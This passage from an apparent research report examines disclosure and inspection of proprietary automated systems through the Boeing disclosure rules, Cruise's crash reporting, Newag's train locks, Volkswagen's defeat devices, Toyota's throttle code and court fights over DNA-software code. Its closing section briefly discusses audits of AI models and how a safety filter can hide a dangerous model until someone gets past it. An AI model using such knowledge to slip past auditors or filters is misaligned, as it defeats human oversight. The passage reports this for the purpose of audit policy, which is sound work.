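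Manufacturers must also report new information or design changes that materially alter what they submitted earlier. That would have covered the increase from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. They must report all of this to the FAA itself, and telling one of their own authorised employees is not enough. The law requires pilots' manuals to describe any system that acts on the flight path without a command, and to explain what to do when it operates incorrectly. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

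The law does not require manufacturers to publish their control logic. The regulator gets the technical detail and the pilots get a functional description, which is roughly what each needs for their work.

Putting the law into practice has been slow. The FAA proposed a binding rule in January 2024. Applicants would have to submit the information within a year of applying or six months before their target date for approval, whichever came first. They would then have three business days to report important changes. Existing manufacturers would have 90 days to submit any known information they had not already provided. Information would count as known if any employee involved in certification knew it, so a company could not excuse an omission by saying that a senior manager like Teal was unaware of it.

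The FAA expected the rule to cost little because manufacturers already submit most of this information to show that a design meets safety standards. This overlap also limits the rule's benefits. The rule would help mainly by making companies label the dangerous items clearly and send them directly to the FAA, whose engineers would otherwise have to find them among thousands of pages.

Meanwhile the agency has relied on temporary guidance, first issued in November 2023. *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport* (FAA, 2025) renewed the guidance until March 17, 2026, and the FAA replaced it a week after it expired with a notice of the same title. The current notice explains how applicants should mark safety information in their certification plans. It also states that it is not legally binding and that work on the rule continues. More than five years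 after Congress acted, the FAA was therefore still requesting much of the information that the law directs it to require. The penalties may be hard to impose in the meantime, because the law leaves the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA, and a company could argue that no binding rule had set them.

### Cruise's account of a pedestrian crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

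Cruise was both vendor and operator, so regulators were the ones who lacked information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had known about the dragging but had relied on the video to reveal it. Poor internet connections interrupted playback in some meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging.

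Cruise also left the dragging out of the written crash report that companies operating automated cars must file with federal regulators. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reporting. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is more damaging than the findings of the law firm, which blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

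A full account could have led the state to take the cars off the road sooner, though it would not have helped the woman. The state received the complete video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Every car in the fleet ran software that might have made the same mistake, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Intellectual property was not the reason given for the omission. One sentence saying that the car had moved again would have been enough for regulators to understand the danger without seeing any code.

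### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

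In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor records and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had told them and the police that it did not have this package. After their experts found evidence of the upload on the car's computer, Tesla located the data on its own server. Tesla denied hiding anything and attributed the failure to mistakes. It did not claim that the missing data was a trade secret.

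The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but Autopilot had failed to prevent the crash. Tesla, the vendor, held logs that investigators needed and could not get from the car itself. It is hard to judge how much the data affected the verdict, because the jury also heard about Tesla's marketing and the design of Autopilot, and did not explain its reasoning.

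Better access to data after the crash could not have prevented it. McGee knew he had to watch the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla had disclosed in its manual that drivers should use automatic steering on controlled-access highways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have built that limit into the car. If they were right, the fault was a design that let the driver ignore information he already had.

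### Limits of accident evidence

All three cases came to light because of serious accidents. Investigators do not write long reports about undocumented functions that never cause harm, so nobody can tell from accident reports how often secrecy is dangerous. Even if vendors had withheld information in every recorded crash, that would prove little if they had also withheld it about every system that worked safely. Estimating the danger would require counting the safe systems with and without hidden control logic, and no such count exists for airliners or automated cars.

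The Denpasar flight partly avoids this problem because it was a near-disaster with a survivor's account. But an extra person was in the cockpit, with time to think while the two pilots flew, so it is impossible to tell how much his knowledge helped and how much it helped just to have him there.

Every crash also had several causes. Flight 610 might have landed safely with a properly working sensor, a fuller maintenance log, a second sensor connected to MCAS or a better manual. Each of these can be called decisive. An investigator who already knows about the crash may also find the danger in an old email more obvious than it was to the people who read it at the time.

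Accident reports probably understate the role of intellectual property, because a confidentiality claim that would keep information from an airline mechanic or a defendant may barely hinder an investigator with the power to obtain it. Congress, for example, obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

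## Code examinations and what they found

People who examine code often start with much less than crash investigators, who have legal powers and a wreck to study. They may have only a machine that behaves oddly or a defendant who disputes a result. In four cases, outsiders managed to read code that its owner had kept secret: the software in Polish trains, Volkswagen's diesel engines and Toyota's electronic throttle, and a DNA program built by New York City.

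### Trains that would not start

In 2021 Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, invited bids to overhaul eleven Impuls trains that were approaching a million kilometres. The manufacturer, Newag, lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), which bid about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less than Newag. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS overhauled the first train using Newag's roughly 20,000-page maintenance manual. The onboard computer then showed the train as ready to run, but no voltage reached the motors. The second train failed in the same way.

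Newag attributed the failures to a "safety system", which SPS could not find in the manual. SPS incurred contractual penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland. In spring 2022 someone at SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for its success in hacking contests. Three of its members took the job.

They had two spare onboard computers but no documentation for them, and the computer maker's tools could load software onto a computer but not copy it off. Eventually they found a debugging interface and extracted the memory byte by byte. They studied the resulting object code with a reverse engineering tool, which they first had to adapt to the computer's processor. They also compared the memory of working trains with that of stranded ones and found settings that differed. Changing those settings got the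 first train started at 8:42 one morning, 48 minutes before a delegation was due from the railway, which had been about to end SPS's contract.

The team took months longer to work out why the trains had stopped. The software varied from train to train, and the team reported several conditions that could disable one.

| Condition | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| The train stood idle for a set time, 10 days in one version and 21 in another | The train would not run |
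| GPS showed that the train had spent days at one of several listed workshops | The train would not run |
| A component had a new serial number | The train would not run |
| The train had covered a million kilometres | The train broke down |
| The date met a three-part test | The computer reported a compressor failure, though the compressor worked |

The workshop coordinates are the hardest to explain innocently. They covered the sites of rival companies and one of Newag's own, for which the code set a separate condition, perhaps for testing. In iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, Michał Kowalczyk, one of the three hackers, said the earliest version of the lock only counted idle days. It locked two trains that were waiting for their overhaul and had never been to SPS. Newag got them running again, and when Dragon Sector examined them afterwards,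 the limit had risen from 10 days to 21 and the software had a new GPS check. If Kowalczyk is right, the change was most likely made during Newag's repair.

The date test contained a mistake. One train was due for servicing in November 2021, and its computer reported a compressor failure if the day was 21 or later, the month was 11 or later, and the year was 2021 or later. The programmer probably meant any date after November 21, 2021. But the computer checked the three numbers separately, so December 1 did not count because its day was less than 21, and no date in January counted because the month was less than 11. The train would therefore lock from November 21 to 30 and from December 21 to 31 each year. It was out of service until January 2022, so nobody saw the fault until November 2022, when the train was in ordinary use.

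The team also found that pressing certain buttons in the cab in the right order released a lock. After the press reported the first rescue, a software update removed that option. The team examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions in 24.

### Newag's reply and its lawsuits

Newag says it never installed anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?"), it argues that it had no motive, because servicing is about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation as a builder of new trains. It blames SPS for taking on work without the necessary skills or a software licence. If outsiders have altered a train's control system, Newag also wants the train out of service until the holder of the software licence has checked it.

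The safety argument has some merit, because people working without documentation can break things. Dragon Sector disabled one of its two spare computers on a bench by loading an older version of the software onto it. On the trains, however, the team changed only stored settings, according to Woźniak in *Newag admits*. It did not modify the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification before the train could run on public tracks, so the train with the date test still had its lock. An undocumented function that stops trains is also a safety problem. iFixit reports that one batch of trains shut down while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, home of another bidder for the Lower Silesian contract, and left passengers stranded.

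Newag has also suggested that the hackers caused the trouble. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and mentioned a theory that the hackers' changes had made the trains "go crazy". But the first trains stopped before SPS hired the hackers, and Newag itself says in its lawsuit that they installed no modified software. Paweł Olszewski (2025), a state secretary at the digital ministry, told parliament that Poland's national computer security team had judged Dragon Sector's technical reports credible. *We've not been trained for this*, a talk that the three hackers gave under the names Redford, q3k and MrTick, reports that train operators told parliamentary hearings they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes, while it denied knowing about any locks.

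If Newag did write the locks, it hid them because a documented lock would not have worked, not to protect intellectual property. The likely aim was to win back repair work. The 5% figure weakens that motive but does not remove it, since Newag had just lost this contract on price. Newag raised intellectual property later, against the people who had examined the code.

Newag has sued SPS and the three hackers in two courts. In Warsaw it wants about 6.5 million zloty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk about 5.1 million for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. Together the claims exceed $3 million. At the first Warsaw hearing, in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private.

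The copyright claim will test the *Top System* ruling, which lets a lawful purchaser decompile a program to correct errors. Newag argues that the hackers only changed a stored value, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile anything. This argument is weak because they could not have known which value to change without studying the program. Newag's better argument is that neither SPS nor the railway ever had a licence for the control software, so neither was a lawful user. The court may have to decide whether a railway that buys a train also acquires the right to use, and therefore repair, the program that runs it.

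In July 2024 SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and Newag had given operators a free software licence (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Newag says the competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it saw the dispute as a civil matter. By the end of 2024 the hackers counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. Prosecutors in Kraków were handling the case in February 2025. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has separately been auditing a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. Both lawsuits were still pending in mid-2025, when three more trains had just locked up. Newag at first refused to unlock them, then gave in.

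### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's cheating came to light before anyone outside the company had read its code. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University used portable analysers to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, recorded nitrogen oxide emissions of 15 to 35 times the legal limit from one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times from another. Both cars had met the limit on rollers in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.

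When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for a function that weakens emission controls outside emissions tests.

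Contag and colleagues (2017) later published an analysis of the code in *How They Did It*, using copies of engine-computer software and technical documents that had leaked to people who tune cars. Broadly, the software compared how far the car had travelled, second by second, with the speed pattern of the official test. It kept the emission controls at full strength while the two matched, and switched to settings that polluted more once the car departed from the pattern. The researchers then wrote a program to search for such functions, ran it on about 900 software images, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. They also found a different kind in cars from Fiat Chrysler.

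Black-box testing can find a hidden function if the tester changes the right conditions. Volkswagen's software detected one well-known laboratory test, so any ordinary drive exposed the difference. The exhaust readings alone could not explain the high emissions on the road, which might have come from a worn part or a poor design. The engine computer's code contained a copy of the test's speed pattern, which showed that the difference was deliberate.

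US law already required Volkswagen to tell regulators about any function that reduced emission controls. The company broke that rule to hide an illegal act, not to protect trade secrets, although the general secrecy of engine software made such a function easier to hide. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

### Two readings of Toyota's throttle

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors and software replace the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. After many drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. Toyota gave NASA's engineers access to its source code. Over ten months, they ran automated checks on more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of parts of the system, and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they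 had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases, but added that this did not prove there was none. The regulator pointed to sticking pedals and to floor mats that trapped the accelerator.

A jury heard a different account in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma when it sped off an exit ramp and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code in a guarded room under a confidentiality order.

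Barr testified that one part of the program, which he called Task X, both set the throttle and ran many of the safety checks on it. A single corrupted bit in memory could stop the task. The throttle would then stay where it was, and the timer meant to detect a stalled program would usually fail to do so. Testers who stopped the task in a real Camry saw the throttle stay open.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before jurors could set punitive damages. Toyota disagreed with the verdict. It had argued that Bookout pressed the wrong pedal, and that nobody had shown the fault happening in ordinary driving.

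| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does an electronic fault explain the complaints? | Did a software fault probably cause this crash? |
| Time | 10 months | About 18 months |
| Code of the separate chip that monitored the main processor | Not available | Examined |
| Memory that corrects corrupted bits | Assumed present | Absent from the 2005 Camry |
| Peak use of the stack, a part of working memory that must not overflow | 41%, on Toyota's figure | 94% |

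The rows on memory explain much of the disagreement. If the hardware corrects corrupted bits, the failure that Barr described is very unlikely. According to Barr, NASA believed that the Camry had this protection because Toyota said so. An inspector with white-box access may still depend on the vendor for facts about the hardware, and an error in them can undermine a careful review of the code.

The two reviews also had different standards of proof. NASA was looking for a fault that could account for a pattern of complaints, while Barr was working for one side in a lawsuit and had to persuade a jury that one crash more likely than not involved a software fault. He showed convincingly that the design was fragile. His evidence that it failed in Bookout's car is weaker, because the failure he described would leave no record, so nobody can confirm it or rule it out.

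Other engineers cannot easily settle the matter, because the court kept Barr's full report of roughly 800 pages secret and the regulator blacked out parts of NASA's report to protect Toyota's confidential information. In the Newag and Volkswagen cases, the companies had something to gain by hiding a particular function. Here, ordinary commercial confidentiality did the harm, because it prevented independent experts from comparing two careful readings of the same code.

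### New York's DNA program

New York City's medical examiner used FST, its in-house program, in more than 1,300 criminal cases. After a 2016 court order forced the office to hand over the code, Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, found a step that was missing from the published method.

FST compares a suspect's DNA with a sample at several locations in the genome, called loci, where people carry different variants. If the variants in a sample at one locus together made up at least 97% of those in the population, FST dropped that locus from its calculation. Almost anyone would partly match there, but even weak evidence can count in a suspect's favour. A defence lawyer who had read only the published method would not have known that the program had discarded any evidence.

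Matthews and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, using samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The program dropped data in 104 of 439 samples (about 24%). The change pushed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. This does not show that a court convicted anyone wrongly, because the size of the effect varies with the sample and a case may include other evidence.

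The medical examiner's office defended FST as reliable. It had replaced the program with STRmix in 2017, the same year the judge made the code public. Cen and colleagues point out that the discovery later helped a defendant in New Jersey, whose lawyers cited FST when they asked to inspect TrueAllele, which uses the same kind of method. A code review can therefore help people who have never dealt with the vendor, but only if the court allows the findings to be made public.

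### Why four cases cannot give a rate

Secrecy hid something important in the trains, the diesel cars and the DNA program, and engineers still disagree about Toyota. But these cases, like the crashes, are not a random sample. People rarely spend months examining a program unless they already suspect it, and those who find nothing seldom publish. NASA's review is an exception because a government agency had promised the public an answer.

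The large shares found within each case may not be representative, because the systems examined already showed signs of trouble. Dragon Sector found undocumented functions in 24 of 29 trains, but operators had asked for help because trains like theirs were breaking down. Contag and colleagues similarly concentrated on manufacturers and engine computers already under suspicion.

Examining every product in a sample chosen without regard to complaints would give a better estimate. The British government did something close to this in 2016, when it tested 37 diesel models from a range of manufacturers. Most polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but the government found no sign that any company other than Volkswagen had used software to recognise the test. The testers did not read the code, so they could have missed a subtler function. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume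 that a whole industry behaves like its worst-known member.

### Legal risks for examiners

Fear of a lawsuit also affects which products people examine. NASA had Toyota's cooperation, and the experts in the Toyota and FST cases had court orders. Dragon Sector had a contract with a workshop but no permission from Newag. In the United States, a team in that position would also have to consider Section 1201, which bans breaking software locks. Criminal penalties apply only to people who violate the ban wilfully and for profit, and can reach $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence.

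The most useful exemption covers good-faith security research. The Librarian of Congress first granted it in 2015, for cars, consumer devices and some medical devices, and extended it to other products in 2018. Researchers may break the lock only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and they must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission. They must also avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such products safer. In July 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency opposed exemptions for car software because it feared that owners would alter their engines and pollute more. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of using software to evade emissions standards in nearly half a million cars.

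In the diesel cars and the DNA program, examiners found software that did what its developers had written it to do. The term "security flaw" describes this poorly, because it usually means a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A second exemption lets vehicle owners, and the workshops they hire, break locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. The rule mentions cars, commercial vehicles and farm machines. A court might extend it to a train, but a workshop could not count on that.

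In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to exempt AI "trustworthiness" research, which tests models for bias and other harmful outputs, from Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. The US Justice Department had supported protecting such work. The Office agreed that the research was valuable but did not think the ban was the main obstacle. Most of the models run on the vendors' computers, and researchers reach them through ordinary accounts. Their main worry is that a company will close the account or sue them for breaking its terms of use, and an exemption would prevent neither. This reasoning is sound for hosted models but less convincing for a model inside a car or a medical device, where a researcher may have to break a digital lock to study it.

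In October 2026, the Office proposed renewing the exemptions for security research and vehicle repair for three years from 2027. Renewal would not broaden the definition of a security flaw, and examiners could still face claims under other laws, including those on contracts, trade secrets and computer misuse. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but it does not bind private companies.

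## Court records of who was allowed to inspect

Court files are the largest written record of disputes over access to proprietary automated systems. Someone who wants to inspect a system has to explain why, the vendor has to explain its refusal, and a judge decides. Trade secrets mattered little in the crash investigations, but vendors often invoke them in court. Most of the files concern software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as prison sentences or benefit payments, and few concern aircraft, trains or cars.

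### Arguments against access

Cen and colleagues surveyed thirteen disputes, counting each group of related lawsuits as one. They started with a law casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed citations and used AI search tools to find more. Because this method favours well-known cases, it can show which arguments recur but not how often each succeeds.

| Argument | Example | Outcome |
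|---|---|---|
| A description of the method is enough | Houston's school district said teachers could read how its scoring model worked | The judge disagreed, because teachers could not check their own scores |
| People make the decisions, not the software | UnitedHealth said its software only guided doctors' decisions on care | The judge refused to narrow the case to that question, but the patients' side did not get the source code |
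| The material is a trade secret | Contractors withheld the decision rules of Michigan's unemployment fraud system | The judge ordered them to produce the rules |
| Disclosure would invade users' privacy | OpenAI resisted handing over ChatGPT logs in a copyright case | The court ordered it to produce 20 million anonymised logs |
| There is nothing to disclose | Workday said its hiring tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so it had no evaluation data | The judge accepted this |

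Intellectual property claims did not always succeed. In Idaho, where officials had refused to explain cuts to disabled people's care budgets, a judge ordered the state to hand over the whole budget tool. The judge also let claimants use a copyrighted questionnaire in their appeals, though its publisher objected. Their lawyers had also asked for records of accuracy tests, but the state had never tested the tool.

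The Houston school district used a model called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss, but the vendor, SAS, refused to show its source code to the district or the teachers. The teachers' expert saw part of the code under a court order but could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on data about other teachers and students. In 2017 the judge declined to make SAS disclose its secrets, reasoning that if secret scores denied teachers due process, the remedy was to stop relying on them. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

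That remedy lets the vendor keep its secrets but gives its customers a reason to buy something they can explain. It works better for a scoring model that a school can do without than for a fleet of trains already in service.

### Twenty-four requests for TrueAllele's code

Courts have held admissibility hearings on TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, in more than fifty criminal cases. Cen and colleagues found 24 in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts refused it in 21 of them.

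| Legal test for scientific evidence | Refused | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (state courts) | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's hybrid test | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert* (state courts) | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert* (federal courts) | 0 | 1 |

Under *Frye*, a judge asks whether specialists generally accept a method. Under *Daubert*, the judge also considers whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs. Nebraska's Supreme Court applied *Daubert* in 2019 and did not require independent testing of the code, although these added factors might seem to favour access.

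Judges relied on earlier rulings about the same program, so the 21 refusals are not independent assessments. They also concern a single vendor, so they do not show how often courts refuse access to other systems.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered the vendor Cybergenetics to disclose the code for its program, TrueAllele, but an appeals court reversed the order. It noted that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and articles, and that published studies had validated the program. It concluded that the defence had not shown a specific need for the code.

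Six years later, the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reached the opposite result. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors then used TrueAllele, which linked him to a revolver.

The New Jersey judges also required the defence to show a specific need. The California defence had lost because it could study the method, but the New Jersey judges wanted to know whether the code carried out the method correctly, which a description of the method cannot show. They also looked at who had tested the program. Cybergenetics staff or law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of 36 validation studies, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version used in Pickett's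 case was newer than any the studies had tested.

The judges could also cite cases in which reading the code had proved useful. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a breathalyser manufacturer to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors. By 2021 another example was FST, New York's DNA program, which had a hidden step that came to light only after a court order.

The New Jersey Appellate Division told trial judges ruling on future requests to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the vendor's intellectual property; and anything else particular to the case.

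Some of the evidence behind the ruling is disputed, though the FST finding does not depend on it. According to briefs in the case, reviewers had found at least 13 coding faults in STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor, one of which affected 60 criminal cases. STRmix (2021) replied within two weeks that some of the briefs' statements about its program were wrong. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. In a later case, the State of New Jersey denied that code review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix.

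### A warning instead of access

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program had calculated them.

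In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It said he could check the information that went into COMPAS and the scores that came out, and that studies elsewhere had found the program reasonably accurate. The court also relied on the vendor's own publications, although it had refused to let the vendor take part in the case.

The court required a written warning in any future report with a COMPAS score. The warning had to state that the vendor kept its calculations secret, that the scores were based on group data, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that the program needed regular adjustment as populations changed. A sentencing judge who reads this has reason to be cautious but still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

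### Showing need without access

Defendants cannot say what is wrong with code they have not seen, and a judge who wants a specific reason for inspection may then refuse to let them see it. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". All three defendants who won access to TrueAllele's code got around the problem by arguing that independent reviewers had found errors in similar programs, an argument that the first person to challenge a new kind of system cannot make.

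Courts still need some threshold for allowing inspection, because without one a litigant with a weak case could demand a vendor's most valuable secrets to force a settlement. It is hard to set a threshold that people can meet without already having access to the system.

### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges to use before trial. Suppose a bus company runs driverless shuttles, and one hits a parked van at dusk. The company sues the vendor for breaking a promise that the shuttles would brake for stationary vehicles. The vendor says the company left a sensor dirty. The company asks for access to the shuttle's logs and a simulator that can replay the crash, both of which the vendor holds.

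The judge first compares each side's models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The request fails if the company can already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the vendor has. Here the company's camera footage shows the crash but not what the sensor detected, and the logs could settle the matter, so the request goes on to the second step.

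Next the judge works out the least access that would let the company reproduce the facts behind its claim. In this case, that might be the crash log and one replay on the same version of the software. The judge divides the benefit of this minimum access by its risk, and does the same for the access the company wants. The benefit is what the company would have to spend to get equivalent access by itself. The risk is the vendor's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum. With invented figures:

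| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: crash log and one replay | $600,000 | $100,000 | 6.0 | Sets the standard |
| Crash log, a year of braking logs and repeated tests | $900,000 | $120,000 | 7.5 | Passes |
| All of that plus the source code | $1,200,000 | $1,120,000 | 1.1 | Fails |

The last row assumes a 5% chance of leaking code worth $20 million, which adds $1 million to the risk. If strict safeguards cut the chance to 0.25%, the added risk would fall to $50,000, the ratio would rise to about 7, and the request would pass. The outcome can therefore depend on a probability that nobody can measure and that the vendor has reason to exaggerate. The judge should also consider each item separately, because the company could otherwise raise the ratio of a risky request by adding harmless but useful material.

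Finally, the vendor may offer a substitute, such as having a neutral engineer run the company's tests and hand over the results. The judge should accept the substitute only if the company could still prove the same facts and the ratio did not fall. A summary by the vendor's own staff would probably not qualify, because the company could not check it. The vendor could also keep everything secret and let the court assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. It could not block access just by calling the material confidential, since the second step already counts that risk. This third step depends on the idea that one form of access can replace another, which researchers can test by experiment.

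### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the European Union, people affected by some automated decisions are entitled to an explanation without first showing that they need one. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

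In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that, under the EU's data protection law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

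The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority to assess, and cannot make the final decision itself. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret.

This requires the company to justify withholding information, whereas the TrueAllele defendants had to justify asking for it. It also lets an official compare the explanation with the actual calculation, which would have helped here because the score contradicted the decision. But the right covers only personal data, so it would not help the bus company get its logs. A plain explanation is also meant to help a customer contest a decision, and an engineer could not use it to find a coding error.

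### Protective orders and code rooms

US courts often compromise by requiring disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Experts typically read source code on an isolated computer in a supervised room. The prosecutor and the defence in *Pickett* both accepted this in principle but could not agree on the terms, and the trial court postponed argument at least seven times while they negotiated.

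Cybergenetics wanted to choose the time and place of the inspection and to record it on video. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who had found FST's hidden step, could not bring a phone and could take notes only by hand. Any breach would trigger an automatic $1 million fine. Adams objected that he could not run the code, document his work properly or email specialists in biology and statistics, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

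The defence also proposed an isolated computer, but its draft gave Adams the software he needed and let him copy relevant lines of code into his report. Anyone who leaked the code would face civil and criminal penalties. Both drafts excluded experts with a stake in competing products, so the defence's draft already addressed the company's main commercial concern.

Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines of the code, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. That estimate better supports letting reviewers use search and analysis tools than refusing them the code. In *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, Zeidman (2026) draws on his work as an expert witness to argue more broadly that parties with weak cases exploit orders that have not kept up with technology.

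AI tools could speed up a review, but courts have begun to restrict them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which a defendant let an AI program read confidential files on his computer. He argued he had not uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. On December 2, 2026, a federal magistrate judge ruled that he had still broken the protective order, which required him to certify certain security safeguards in writing first. An expert who wants to use AI on a vendor's code should therefore settle the conditions before the inspection starts.

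### Cases missing from the record

Judges often decide access disputes in minor orders that legal databases index poorly, so any survey will miss some. Settlements keep other disputes out of the record. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without any human involvement. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud. The first of three main lawsuits settled in 2017, before the claimants had full access to the system's internals.

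Cen and colleagues report that cases often settled after a court compelled disclosure and clear flaws emerged, so the public record may contain the least information about the cases where inspection was most useful.

Other disputes never reach a court. An inspection requires a lawyer, an expert and money, and a defendant who pleads guilty early may never learn how the software worked. An operator that depends on a vendor for parts and updates also has good reason not to sue. Houston's school district admitted that it had never audited the scores it used against its teachers, and SAS's refusal to show the district the code became public only because the teachers sued.

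## Experiments that vary what auditors and operators know

When a vendor offers a court or regulator a substitute for the access they asked for, someone has to judge whether the substitute would reveal as much. Court records are a poor guide because lawsuits aren't repeated with more documents. Experimenters can repeat the same audit with different levels of access, and can give the same task to people who know different amounts about the automation they supervise.

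### The dispute over black-box access

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading AI systems mostly had black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little because such auditors miss rare failures and cannot test a model separately from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A dangerous model behind a good filter may therefore look safe until someone gets past the filter. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the vendor's own test results. To prevent leaks, a vendor could let auditors run any analysis on the model without letting them copy its weights.

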